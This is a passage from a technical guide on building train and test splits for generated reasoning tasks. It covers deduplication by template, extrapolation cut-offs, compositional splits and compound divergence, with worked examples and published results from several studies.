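| The four terms shown | 500 | The whole rule, and sometimes the answer in a shifted copy |
| The rule, p and q | 57 | The value of p |
| The value of p | 3 | Only the general form of the rule |

Splitting by rule puts the sequence 2, 5, 14, 41 and its shifted copy on the same side, because both have p = 3 and q = −1. But if the researcher takes the rule from the settings, the sequence 2, 2, 2, 2 can end up on both sides, since it belongs to three rules. Assigning all constant sequences to p = 1 and q = 0 prevents this. A stricter canonical form makes an ID test more like an OOD test. For example, splitting by p alone keeps whole levels out of training, so the test set is no longer ID.

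In word problems, renaming the people in order of appearance is not enough to detect duplicates if the sentences can also be reordered. For example, the problem about Ana could be rewritten as: "Mia has twice as many pears as Leo. Leo has 3 more pears than Sam. Sam has 4 pears. How many pears does Mia have?" If the people are renamed person 1, person 2 and so on, person 1 has 4 apples in Ana's version but twice as many pears as person 2 in Mia's.

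Working backwards from the question fixes this. Mia has 2 × Leo's number, Leo has 3 + Sam's number, and Sam has 4, so the problem becomes 2 × (3 + 4). Cleo's number in the original problem gives the same expression. Replacing the numbers with a placeholder then produces a template. Working backwards also drops sentences that don't affect the answer, so if the number of irrelevant sentences is a difficulty parameter, the researcher should record it separately.

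For programs, a parser can ignore spacing and rename variables in order of appearance. The earlier example that adds 2 to x four times then has the same form whether its variable is x or total. More rules could treat `x += 2` and `x = x + 2` as the same, or remove branches that never run. No set of such rules is complete, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

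Another approach compares what the puzzles' programs do. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) describes generated puzzles in which the solver must infer a transformation from three examples. Each puzzle has a program that carries out its transformation, and two puzzles count as duplicates if their programs give the same output on every input tested. Programs that disagree on any input are different, so this test never misses a true duplicate, but it may discard some puzzles that differ only on untested inputs.

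Checking for equivalent instances needs care when the task is to predict a program's output. If the numbers in the code count as inputs, a loop that starts at x and adds d to it n times is equivalent to the formula x + n × d. But a model may be able to evaluate the formula and still fail to follow the loop, so treating them as duplicates would remove a useful test.

Some tasks, such as instructions written in free text, have no obvious canonical form. *ASIL* (2026), which trains agents to operate software, builds a fingerprint for each candidate training task from features such as its words, short strings of characters, required actions and rules for checking success. A language model then labels the most suspicious pairs of training and test tasks as exact duplicates, near duplicates, the same template, the same domain but distinct, or unrelated. The audit had rejected none of the 512 training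 tasks selected, but only 91 met its strictest standard. Such an audit reduces overlap but does not give the guarantee that a template hash does.

Any filter is worth testing on deliberate duplicates. A researcher can rename the variables and reorder the sentences in a hundred training instances, then check that the filter catches all of them.

### A worked recipe and its leaks

*Reasoning Gym* has many generators with quite different texts, so the simplest filter is the easiest to apply to all of them. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* uses this filter to remove duplicates from a pool of easy questions before the 80 to 20 split, and keeps at most 3,000 training questions per task. For the harder of the two OOD test sets, the researchers generate questions from a different seed and remove any that are also in the training set. They do the same for the held-out tasks.

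Removing duplicates before the split ensures that no question text appears in both the training and test sets. It also reduces the share of the smallest levels, whose questions repeat most often, but it affects both sets equally. Removing training questions from the harder set is still necessary, because a different seed alone would not prevent overlap.

The recipe still allows several kinds of leakage between training and test sets. One training task is to convert values from 0 to 1,000 between number bases from 2 to 16. Suppose each question gives a number in one base and asks for it in another. There are then 1,001 × 15 × 14 = 210,210 possible questions. A training set of 3,000 questions covers only about 1.4 per cent of them, but it would include about 95 per cent of the possible values. Most values in the test set would therefore have appeared in training with a different pair of bases.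 To show that a model can convert numbers that were not in its training set, a researcher would have to split by value, so that no value appears in both sets.

Another trained task is to count rectangles in a picture made of text characters. The easy setting allows up to 10 rectangles and the hard one up to 15, so they overlap, as the settings for chains of additions do. Removing training questions from the hard set takes out only identical pictures, so a picture of seven rectangles in new positions stays. If every number from 1 to 15 is equally likely, two-thirds of the "hard" questions have 10 or fewer rectangles. Keeping only questions with a recorded count of 11 or more would make the hard set properly OOD.

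The recipe also does not check whether training and test instances share a template, so two number sequences that follow the same rule from different starting points can end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set.

### Easy levels run out first

Raising a difficulty parameter often multiplies the number of possible questions, so easy levels run out of new questions long before hard levels do. In Zaremba and Sutskever's addition task, the network adds two numbers, each between 1 and 10^length. The table shows how likely a newly drawn question is to be a repeat after 10,000 training questions at the same length.

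| Length | Possible questions | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 0.01% |

If only new random seeds separate the test set from the training set, a model could answer every question of length 1 correctly from memory, but almost none of length 4. A drop in accuracy from length 1 to length 4 would then reflect both harder arithmetic and fewer memorised answers.

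When a level has few enough instances to list, the researcher can divide all of them between training and testing. For example, the researcher could use 400 of the 500 sequences for training and the other 100 for testing. The training program then draws only from the 400 and can reuse them without limit. A test of 100 questions gives a rough score, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points at 50 per cent accuracy. If training takes little compute, the researcher can divide the sequences into five groups of 100 and train five models, each with a different group held out for testing, so that every sequence is a test question once.

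Template splits run into trouble even sooner. Suppose each step of a word problem uses one of three relations: "more than", "fewer than" or "times as many". There are then 243 five-step templates but only three one-step templates. If each template has a 17/23 chance of going to training, there is a 40 per cent chance that all three one-step templates go there, leaving no one-step problems in the test set. If one of them goes to the test set, the training data will contain no one-step problems with that relation, and the test will be closer to measuring generalisation to a new rule.

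A partition can also be less strict than it looks, because easy questions occur inside harder ones. A researcher may hold out 7 + 8 at length 1, but the same sum comes up in 17 + 28, and a worked solution may even spell it out. At such easy levels, memorising the answers is arguably part of the intended procedure, just as people memorise single-digit sums. It makes sense to leave these levels in the training data, label them as memorisable, and report their scores separately from the average, along with the number of possible questions and the share of test questions that also appeared in training.

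## Test sets harder than the training data

An extrapolation split tests a model on instances harder than any in its training data. Researchers pick a difficulty parameter, cap its value in the training data at a cut-off, and test on instances above that cut-off. Mordig and colleagues, for example, set the cut-off at five inference steps and test on instances with up to eighteen.

ID accuracy is the average accuracy over the trained levels, and OOD accuracy is the average over the levels above the cut-off. The generalisation gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. Accuracy usually falls as problems get longer, partly because each extra step is another chance for an error, so testing up to 30 steps instead of 18 would normally widen the gap for the same model. A generalisation gap is therefore hard to interpret without the cut-off and the list of tested levels.

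### Where to put the cut-off

The training data should contain several values of the parameter, because a model can fit data with only one value without learning how the answer depends on it. In the sequence generator, training on p = 1, 2 and 3 instead of p = 1 alone rules out the shortcut of repeating the last step, although the model could still learn three separate rules and have none for p = 4. With more values below the cut-off, separate rules become harder to learn than the general one.

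The cut-off also has to be well below the difficulty at which even a capable model is guessing. If that happens at ten steps, a cut-off of nine leaves almost nothing to measure. The trained model also has to do well at the cut-off itself, because otherwise a low score above it may just continue a decline that began within the training range.

An average over the training region can hide such a decline, since training data often consist mostly of easy instances. In the iGSM word problems of Ye and colleagues, the generator can draw two whole numbers between 1 and the maximum and use the smaller one as the number of operations, which speeds up training by producing more easy problems. With a maximum of 15, the average problem has about 5.5 operations, and only one in 225 has 15. Ye and colleagues therefore test separately on problems with exactly 15 operations, which gives a more informative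 comparison.

### Buffers and tiers

Some researchers leave a buffer, a range of levels just above the cut-off that they use for neither training nor testing. Ye and colleagues train one group of models on up to 15 operations and test on 20 to 23, and train another on up to 21 and test on 28 to 32. A buffer helps when the recorded difficulty is imprecise. For instance, a program with 16 operations may have one in a branch that never runs, so it executes only 15, which is within the training range. A buffer also excludes problems that a model could solve by slightly extending its usual method.

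A buffer hides where accuracy starts to fall. Testing the levels in the buffer takes little extra work, so it is usually better to include them and report their scores separately. Graded tiers do this by dividing the levels above the cut-off into bands. *StepJEPA* (2026), for example, trains a path-finding task on shortest paths of 4 to 12 cells and tests on paths of 13–15, 16–20, 21–28 and 29–40 cells. It uses the two nearer tiers for a model with 164 million parameters and the two farther tiers for one with 19 million, so the four scores would not form a single curve.

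Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, define short, medium and long ranges of problem length for 18 algorithmic tasks. They train only on short problems and test on 500 problems from each range, which keeps the standard error of each score below 2.3 percentage points. Their method, TAIL, trains a language model on worked solutions that imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that works in very small steps. They compare it with two earlier ways of writing out additions, one that labels the digits with their positions and one that writes the digits in reverse order.

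| Training method | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position labels | 57.0% | 34.5% | 24.0% |
| Reversed digits | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| TAIL | 97.0% | 92.5% | 86.5% |

Reversing the digits gives the smallest drop in accuracy, 4.5 points from short to long problems, but only because accuracy was already low on short ones. Having two tiers above the cut-off also helps, because tasks that look about equally easy to extrapolate on medium problems can differ on long ones. The TAIL model scored 94.2 per cent on medium problems and 90.0 on long ones in a task that requires simulating a process step by step, but 91.8 and 62.0 per cent in a task for a greedy algorithm, which takes the best immediate choice at every step.

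### Longer word problems

The iGSM results show how much an extrapolation split can add to what we learn from an ID score. The test problems were longer than any training problem, but Ye and colleagues used the same limit on the number of quantities stated in a problem for training and testing (20 for the group trained on up to 15 operations, 28 for the other group). The table shows how often a model's whole solution was correct when the question came after the problem. In the table, "a third above the cut-off" means 20 or 28 operations, and "half above" means 23 or 32.

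| Model | Cut-off | All trained levels | At the cut-off | A third above | Half above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 15 | 100% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 77.9% |
| 12 layers | 21 | 100% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 84.3% |
| 4 layers, wide | 21 | 97.0% | 71.7% | 46.3% | 27.3% |
| 20 layers, narrow | 21 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 90.9% |

The 12-layer models kept most of their accuracy well beyond anything in their training data, so they must have learned more than a list of solution patterns for each length. The other two models have about the same number of parameters as each other, arranged differently. Their ID averages differ by only 3 points, but their scores differ by 28 points at the cut-off and by 64 points at 32 operations. The 4-layer model's difficulties mostly start inside the training region, but its ID average hides them because most problems in that region are easy.

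Ye and colleagues also built an OOD test called "reask", which keeps the text of a problem but asks for a different quantity. In the problem about Ana, Ben and Cleo, the new question might be how many apples Ben has. The solution then takes one step instead of two, and the sentence about Cleo becomes irrelevant. Re-asked problems can therefore need fewer operations than the originals, but they mix relevant and irrelevant sentences differently from the training problems.

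The models' correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps on ordinary test problems, including those above the cut-off. On re-asked problems that originally needed 32 operations, the 12-layer model computed an average of 0.44 unnecessary quantities per correct solution. The model could calculate for longer than in training, but it was less reliable at picking out what the question required when problems were re-asked.

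### One parameter at a time

When a test set raises several parameters together, it can be unclear which one lowers accuracy, as the combined task of Merrill and colleagues showed. It is therefore best to start with one test set for each parameter.

*An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025) uses test sets harder than the training data to evaluate small models that write out each step of a program's execution. The training programs have 5 to 40 lines, 5 to 103 execution steps, at most 10 variables and an input list of 5 to 10 integers. Each of the four OOD test sets exceeds the training range on one of these factors and keeps the others fixed.

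The difficulty factors are linked, so varying one while keeping the others fixed takes some care. A program that loops over its input takes about twice as many steps on a list of 20 numbers as on a list of 10. A test of longer lists should therefore use only programs that still finish within 103 steps, or it will also test longer executions.

A fifth test set can then raise all four factors together, to show whether they interact.

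"More steps" can also mean several things in the same experiment. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), the training programs have execution traces of at most 128 lines, while the longest test program has 7,552, about 60 times as many. The model produces the trace one step at a time, in separate prompts, and a technique called PENCIL stops the text it reads from growing throughout the run. The total trace length is therefore far outside the training range, but the input length at each step may not be. Testing whether a model can keep track of a long input would require a split on the input length at each step.

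### Larger numbers and more numbers

The DeepMind Mathematics Dataset, which Saxton and colleagues published in 2019, is an early example of a dataset with separate extrapolation tests. It has an "interpolation" (ID) test for every question type in training and "extrapolation" tests for some of them. The paper lists 39 question types and 15 extrapolation tests. Six of the 15 use larger numbers, for example in multiplication or rounding. Another six use more numbers, such as longer sums or longer lists to sort. The remaining three use larger polynomials or draw more letters from a bag in probability questions.

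A transformer with 30 million parameters did best of the models that Saxton and colleagues trained, averaging 0.76 on the interpolation tests and 0.50 on the extrapolation tests. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one character at a time, averaged 0.57 and 0.41.

The extrapolation average combines very different results. The models did well at rounding larger numbers than in training, comparing more numbers, and adding and subtracting larger numbers. But when the training sums had up to ten numbers, the models failed completely on sums with more. Saxton and colleagues suspect that the models added all the numbers in parallel instead of keeping a running total. Consistent with this, the transformer scored at least 90 per cent on adding and subtracting several numbers, but only about 50 per cent on expressions that mix all four operations with brackets, which require intermediate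 results. If a single test had used both longer sums and larger numbers, the models would still have failed, but the result would not have shown that the number of terms was the cause.

The interpolation average (0.76) and the extrapolation average (0.50) cover different question types, so the difference between them is not the generalisation gap. The interpolation average includes factorisation and testing for prime numbers, which were among the hardest types and have no extrapolation test. The extrapolation average includes rounding and finding the place value of a digit, which were among the easiest.

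Suppose a model scores 100 per cent on place value and 20 per cent on factorisation in the interpolation tests, and 95 per cent on place value in the extrapolation test. Its average would be 60 per cent for interpolation and 95 per cent for extrapolation. It would seem to do better on harder questions, even though its score on place value, the only question type in both, fell by 5 points. The actual difference of 0.26 between the two averages could be too large or too small because they cover different question types. Saxton and colleagues also give the scores for each question type, so readers can compare each extrapolation test with its own interpolation test.

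### An extrapolation test for number sequences

The DeepMind dataset has two types of questions about number sequences, finding the next term and finding a formula for the nth term, but it has no extrapolation test for either. The sequence generator can produce one for next-term questions. The table shows three possible tests.

| Test set | Training questions | Test questions | Example | Answer |
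|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger multiplier | p = 1, 2 or 3 | p = 4 or more | 2, 7, 27, 107, next term | 427 |
| Later term | 1 to 3 terms ahead | 4 to 6 terms ahead | 2, 3, 5, 9, fourth term ahead | 129 |
| Second-order rule | Order one, five terms shown | Order two, five terms shown | 2, 5, 7, 12, 19, next term | 31 |

Raising the multiplier also takes some answers outside the trained range (−279 to 1,089). To test only the multiplier, the researcher can keep just the sequences whose answers stay within that range. Excluding constant sequences, which p = 1 can also produce, 64 such sequences exist at p = 4, 18 at p = 5 and none at p = 10. For larger multipliers, the researcher can run a separate test with p = 1 to 3 and larger first terms to estimate how much of the drop comes from the size of the numbers.

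Testing on later terms requires a change to the training data. The original generator always asks for the fifth term, so a model trained on it might score low only because it ignores the new wording. If the training questions ask for one, two or three terms ahead, the model has to learn what the request means, and the test then extends a pattern it has already seen. The answers can also fall outside the range of the training data, since the tenth term can reach 265,716 at p = 3. Limiting the test to p = 2 keeps nearly all the answers within the range that the training data cover at p = 3.

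The second-order test is the hardest. If the training questions include only first-order rules, the model never sees a term that depends on the two before it during training. Showing five terms in both training and test questions at least keeps them the same length. A milder version trains on first- and second-order rules and tests on third-order rules. Every question should then show seven terms, the minimum that a third-order rule normally needs.

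### Which kind of length matters

Extrapolating on the same task can seem easy or impossible, depending on what the researcher counts as length. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu et al., 2022) shows this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The simple procedure of starting with "even" and switching the answer at every 1 works for any length.

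Anil and colleagues fine-tuned language models on strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40 bits. Accuracy was close to perfect within the trained lengths and fell as the strings got longer. Increasing the model size from 244 million to 64 billion parameters made little difference.

The other split kept every string at 30 bits and varied the number of ones, with 10 to 20 in training and 1 to 30 in testing. Accuracy was 100 per cent inside the trained range and, on average, no better than guessing outside it. The models often gave the same answer to every string with far more ones than zeros, or far fewer, so they scored close to 100 per cent on one count and 0 per cent on the next. Anil and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to count all the ones at once and look up the answer for that count. This shortcut works only for counts that appeared in training.

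The split by number of bits is less strict because strings of different lengths can have the same number of ones. A random 30-bit string has 15 ones on average, and a 20-bit training string can also have 15. A model that has only learned the answers for particular counts can therefore still get some of the longer strings right. Fixing the number of bits removes this overlap.

Anil and colleagues found a similar distinction in programs that assign true or false to a series of variables, where the task is to give the value of the last one. For a transformer, the longest chain of dependencies leading to the answer was a better measure of difficulty than the number of operations, the natural measure. This chain is short in a 20-line program whose last variable depends only on two values set at the start. The model did well on programs with more operations than in training, provided their dependency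 chains were no longer than in training.

Word problems also have two kinds of length. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) represents each solution as a tree that leads from the stated facts to the answer. Depth is the largest number of steps between a fact and the answer, and width is the number of facts. The problem about Ana, Ben and Cleo has depth 2 and width 3, and every further comparison in the chain adds one to both. To vary width alone, a generator can state how many apples each of eight people has and ask for the total, which gives width 8 and depth 1.

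Opedal and colleagues gave language models easy worked examples in the prompt, without training them, and then tested them on harder problems. Accuracy fell as problems got deeper and wider, and the models found width harder. When one sentence was moved to the front of a problem, the models did worst if it came from the middle, not the end. If the distance moved were used as a difficulty parameter, accuracy would therefore rise again at the highest levels.

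### Longer inputs and larger values

Hashemi and colleagues distinguish length generalisation from value generalisation. A length test uses longer inputs than training, with numbers from the same range. A value test keeps the training length but uses numbers that never occurred in training. Hashemi and colleagues trained small models on eleven algorithmic tasks, using inputs of length 8 for most tasks, and tested each model on inputs of length 64 (16 for the two graph tasks) and, separately, on new values.

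On the task of finding the points on the outer boundary of a set, the paper's own model design had an F1 score of 95 per cent in the length test and 34 per cent in the value test. F1 is an accuracy measure that counts both missed points and points wrongly included. On the task of marking the kth smallest number in a list, the same design scored 68 and 44 per cent, while a standard transformer scored 3 and 0 per cent. From the length test alone, a researcher might conclude that the model had learned the boundary algorithm.

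In the boundary task, the training coordinates run from 0 to 10 and the value test's coordinates run from 11 to 21. The test is no harder mathematically, because subtracting 11 from every coordinate turns a test question into one that could have come from the training data, with the same answer. The low score shows that the model depended on the particular numbers. A value test can therefore reveal a failure even when the intended procedure takes no more work, whereas a length test normally makes the procedure longer.

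These tests are hard because the training data contain only one input length. To test whether a model can extend a pattern, rather than whether its design happens to suit inputs of any length, researchers should train it on several lengths.

### Recursive models in 2026

Recursive reasoning models apply a small network to the same problem many times, improving an internal state at each pass. They might extrapolate well, since a longer problem could take more passes. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained three such models (HRM, TRM and URM) and compared them with their own design on two generated tasks with OOD splits.

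In the arithmetic task, each question gives three to eight numbers from 1 to 9 and a final value, and the model has to work out which operators produce that value. Both test sets use combinations of numbers that are absent from the training data. One has final values from 0 to 101, the same range as in training, and the other has final values from 102 to 201, so the two sets differ only in their final values.

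The other task is the Game of Life, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a grid of live and dead cells. Given a starting pattern and a number of updates, the model has to predict the resulting grid. For some patterns, the training data contain only the earlier updates, and four OOD tests go 1, 2, 3 or 10 updates further. A fifth uses new starting patterns. The table shows the share of completely correct answers, and the OOD result for the Game of Life is an average over these five tests.

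| Model | Arithmetic, values 0–101 | Arithmetic, values 102–201 | Game of Life, ID | Game of Life, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 92.0% | 13.8% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| TRM | 98.8% | 36.2% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| URM | 95.6% | 28.5% | 55.4% | 55.3% |
| New design | 96.3% | 71.2% | 66.1% | 65.8% |

TRM has the best ID score in arithmetic but only about half the OOD accuracy of the new design. Part of the drop for all four models may come from a change in the kind of solution required. Adding eight numbers from 1 to 9 gives at most 72, so every final value above 101 requires multiplication, while many values in the trained range do not. The split by value therefore also changes how often each operator appears.

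How the network was trained mattered as much as its design. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained the new model in eight ways that differed only in how many of the repeated passes the training signal could reach. The version with the highest ID accuracy, 99.6 per cent, scored 8.8 per cent on the larger values. The version in the table had one of the lower ID scores and the highest OOD score. Anil and colleagues also found that, on parity, models with almost equal ID loss but different learning rates and batch sizes performed very differently on longer strings.

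An ID test is therefore a poor guide for choosing between such versions, but choosing by the OOD score can inflate that score. The 71.2 per cent is the best of eight results on the same test, so it is probably slightly too high, although another version also reached 65.5 per cent. To avoid this problem, the researcher can use the tier nearest the cut-off to choose the training settings and keep the farther tiers for the final score.

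In the Game of Life, accuracy barely changed with the number of extra updates. In one training run, the new model scored 64.0 per cent on the ID test and the same on questions one and ten updates further. However, each pattern has its own training cut-off. If training stops at update 8 for one pattern and at update 30 for another, a question about update 18 of the first pattern goes beyond that pattern's training data but not beyond the number of updates that training covers overall. The flat scores show that the model can predict states of a pattern later than those it was trained on. Testing whether it can also handle more updates than any training question required would take a single cut-off for all patterns, such as training on updates 1 to 20 and testing on 21 to 50.

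## Test sets with unseen combinations, rules or task types

Besides making problems longer or using larger numbers, researchers can change the kind of problem while keeping its size the same. The table shows four ways to do this with the example tasks, starting with the mildest.

| What is new | Training contains | Test question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | p = 3 with q of zero or more, and negative q with p = 1 or 2 | 2, 5, 14, 41, next term | 122 |
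| Rule | Sequences in which each term depends only on the last | 1, 4, 5, 9, 14, next term | 23 |
| Representation | Programs that repeatedly multiply and add | "A number starts at 2. Every day it triples and then drops by 1. What is it after four days?" | 122 |
| Task type | Number sequences | "Ana has 4 apples. Ben has 3 more than Ana. How many does Ben have?" | 7 |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some models do well on new rules that resemble those in training but badly on a familiar problem in a new format.

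### Holding out a combination

A researcher can build a combination split from the sequence generator by leaving every setting with p = 3 and negative q out of training. With nine negative values of q and nine first terms, this removes 81 of the 513 settings. The other 432 include 90 with p = 3 and 162 with negative q, but none with both.

Four of the 81 settings produce the constant sequences of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, which training already contains under p = 1 and q = 0. Removing these four leaves 77 test questions. Neither these questions nor their shifted copies, which follow the same rules, can appear in training.

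Leaving out these settings also narrows the range of answers in training. The lowest answer in the remaining settings is −119, but six of the 77 test questions have lower ones. For example, the sequence 1, −6, −27, −90 continues with −279. A researcher who wants to test only the combination can drop those six questions or score them separately.

The split can expose a shortcut that an ID test would miss. In the remaining settings, whenever all four terms are positive, p is 3 exactly when the last term is at least three times the one before it. A model could learn this comparison instead of working out p from the differences. Given 2, 5, 14, 41, the comparison would rule out p = 3, because 41 is less than 3 × 14. If the model then used p = 2, it would compute q = 41 − 2 × 14 = 13 and answer 2 × 41 + 13 = 95 instead of 122. The comparison fails on every test question with four positive terms,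 because a negative q makes the last term less than three times the one before.

Word problems and programs allow similar splits. The generator could produce training chains in which "3 more than" comes before "twice as many" but never the reverse, or training programs with loops and if-statements but no if-statement inside a loop. The researcher should check that the model can handle each element separately, since otherwise a low score may not be caused by difficulty combining them.

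### Measuring how new the combinations are

All 77 test questions have p = 3 and a negative q, but only 21 per cent of training settings have p = 3, so a low score could mean that the model is weak on p = 3 in general. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed avoiding this problem by giving the training and test sets the same elements (atoms) in nearly the same proportions, but in combinations (compounds) that differ as much as possible.

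They measure the difference between two sets with the formula

divergence = 1 − Σ t^α × s^(1 − α),

where t is the share of an element or combination in the training set, s is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all of them. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. The exponent α is 0.5 for elements and 0.1 for combinations.

A case with only two combinations, A and B, shows the effect of α. In both rows, the test set is 10 per cent A and 90 per cent B.

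| Training set | Divergence with α = 0.5 | Divergence with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 100% A, no B | 0.68 | 0.87 |

For the first row with α = 0.1, the sum is 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.12 + 0.72, so the divergence is about 0.15. With the lower α, a combination that is rare in training adds little to the divergence, while one that is absent adds a lot. This is appropriate because a model that has seen a combination even occasionally has had a chance to learn it.

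In the sequence split, each question has two elements, the value of p and the sign of q (counting zero as non-negative). No test combination occurs in training, so the compound divergence is 1. The 432 training settings contain 864 elements, of which 90 are p = 3 and 162 are negative q. Each of these two makes up half of the elements in the test set. The atom divergence is therefore 1 − (√(90/864 × 0.5) + √(162/864 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.47, whereas Keysers and colleagues recommend at most 0.02.

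A balanced design solves this. The researcher divides q into low (−9 to −4), middle (−3 to 3) and high (4 to 9) values. The test set combines p = 1 with high q, p = 2 with middle q and p = 3 with low q, and training uses the other six combinations. If the generator draws every combination in a set equally often, each value of p and each band of q makes up a third of each set. The atom divergence is then 0 and the compound divergence is still 1. The test set must again exclude constant sequences, which the generator can redraw.

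Keysers and colleagues developed the measure for CFQ, a dataset for translating English questions about films and people into database queries. A program generates the questions from rules and records which rules and rule combinations it used for each. According to Google Research's summary of *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, the compound divergence of their splits ranged from 0 to 0.7, the highest they could reach. The accuracy of three standard neural networks fell steeply as compound divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up study, reports the same relationship for networks designed to combine familiar elements in new ways.

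Designing a split by hand is impractical when there are many elements. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) describes a procedure that starts from an initial split and swaps examples between the training and test sets until every element appears in training at least once. It then makes swaps that raise the compound divergence without breaking this condition, until it finds no more. The condition is looser than a limit on atom divergence, since an element that appears once in training could be common in the test set.

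### Combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies three kinds of OOD test to mathematics problems. The benchmark has 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. The first kind of test uses harder problems from a trained family, the second combines two trained skills, and the third requires a strategy not taught in training.

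For the tests on harder problems, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems at levels 1 and 2 and tested it on higher levels of the same families. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They set the cut-off between training and test levels so that the model got less than 50 per cent of the training problems right before this training, which left room for improvement.

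The gains varied widely. On Zebra Logic, a family of puzzles in which clues determine who has what, accuracy started at 30 per cent and rose by 61 points on the trained levels and 53 points on harder problems. In geometry, it started below 15 per cent and rose by 31 points on the trained levels and 8 points on harder problems. The geometry model still got more than half of the problems wrong at the trained levels, so its low score on harder ones is weak evidence about how well it extrapolates.

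Adding harder training problems did not always raise accuracy at the next level. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6 to 10 per cent. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3 per cent.

For the combined tests, the model practised two skills on separate problems and then faced problems that needed both. In one pair, some training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and others for the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

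x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

The two polynomials factorise into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is their common factor, x² + 1. Training did not improve accuracy on this test. For most other pairs of skills it improved accuracy by only around 6 points, although accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69 per cent.

Sun and colleagues chose problems that a model cannot solve by applying one skill after the other. This makes the test much stricter than the sequence split, where the usual procedure solves the unseen combination without any change. Some of the separate skills also stayed weak, and a model that fails at one part of a problem will fail the whole problem. Accuracy on one pattern-matching family, for example, rose only from 6 to 22 per cent.

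Results also depended on which skills were paired. The two most successful pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in a pair with a related one, the gain shrank substantially, and replacing both often eliminated it or turned it into a loss. A researcher who tested only one pair could therefore conclude either that the model combines skills or that it doesn't, depending on the pair.

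The new-strategy tests look like training problems but defeat the trained method. In one family, the model learns to solve polynomial equations by trying fractions built from the first and last coefficients. The test includes

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0,

which has no such solution. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4. Either one gives x = 8^(1/5) − 4^(1/5), or about 0.196.

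Accuracy on these tests was often still zero after training. The largest gain was 10 points, and the model's working showed that it had solved only simple variants on which the old method still worked. In the matrix rank family, the model already solved 70 per cent of the new-strategy problems before training. Training raised its accuracy on ordinary rank problems by 56 points but lowered it on the new-strategy ones by 30 points. Without a test before training, the remaining 40 per cent would have looked like partial success.

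Sun and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from early 2025, whose accuracy fell from near 100 per cent at the easiest level to about zero at the hardest. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

### New rules

An unseen rule makes a fair test only if the question contains enough information to determine the answer. A number sequence, for example, must show enough terms. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* meets this requirement by putting the rule in the question. Each question gives the Python code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and asks for several inputs that produce that output. One such function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, treating the first digit as the one after the last. For the output 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42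 are all correct.

The 50,000 training questions use 18 functions, have outputs of four to six digits and ask for two inputs each. After reinforcement learning, the same 7-billion-parameter model as in OMEGA scored about 91 per cent on six functions it had not trained on, with the other settings unchanged. The six functions share building blocks with the 18, such as operations on neighbouring digits, and *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* deliberately keeps them easy. It then makes the questions harder in four ways, with 1,024 questions for each:

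- **More answers.** The question asks for three to six inputs.
- **Longer outputs.** The output has six to ten digits.
- **Both.** The output is longer and the question asks for more inputs.
- **Length change.** The functions make the output one digit longer or shorter than the input, which no training function does.

Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent on the set with more answers but fell to 6 per cent on the length-change set. The new functions may not be the only reason for the drop, because the length-change set seems to change several things at once. Its published example has a nine-digit output and requires three inputs as answers. The set with longer outputs is also flawed, because six-digit outputs occur in training too.

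The model's written reasoning explains more of the drop. On the ID questions, it worked backwards from the output in 85 per cent of its answers, as in the example with 22. On the three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole inputs and checked them one by one. Most of its failures were loops of such guesses that ran until the model reached its length limit. Another language model sorted the answers into these two groups and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 samples.

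Changing the training data made a large difference but left ID accuracy about the same. For a second model, half of the training questions used functions with exactly one input for each output, where guessing rarely succeeds. The table shows results on the length-change set, averaged over three training runs.

| Training functions | Accuracy | Answers that work backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Several inputs per output | 5.3% | 48.3% |
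| Half with one input per output | 21.7% | 93.3% |

The gain did not come from variety alone, because adding more functions with several inputs per output did not have this effect. Working backwards was not enough by itself either. Raising the share of one-input questions to three-quarters made the model work backwards even more often, but it was less accurate than with an equal mix. In a sample of 128 OOD questions, it made calculation errors on 33 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the equal mix. It also sometimes gave fewer answers than the question asked for. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer shows whether the model used a wrong method or carried out a right one badly.

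### The same problem in another form

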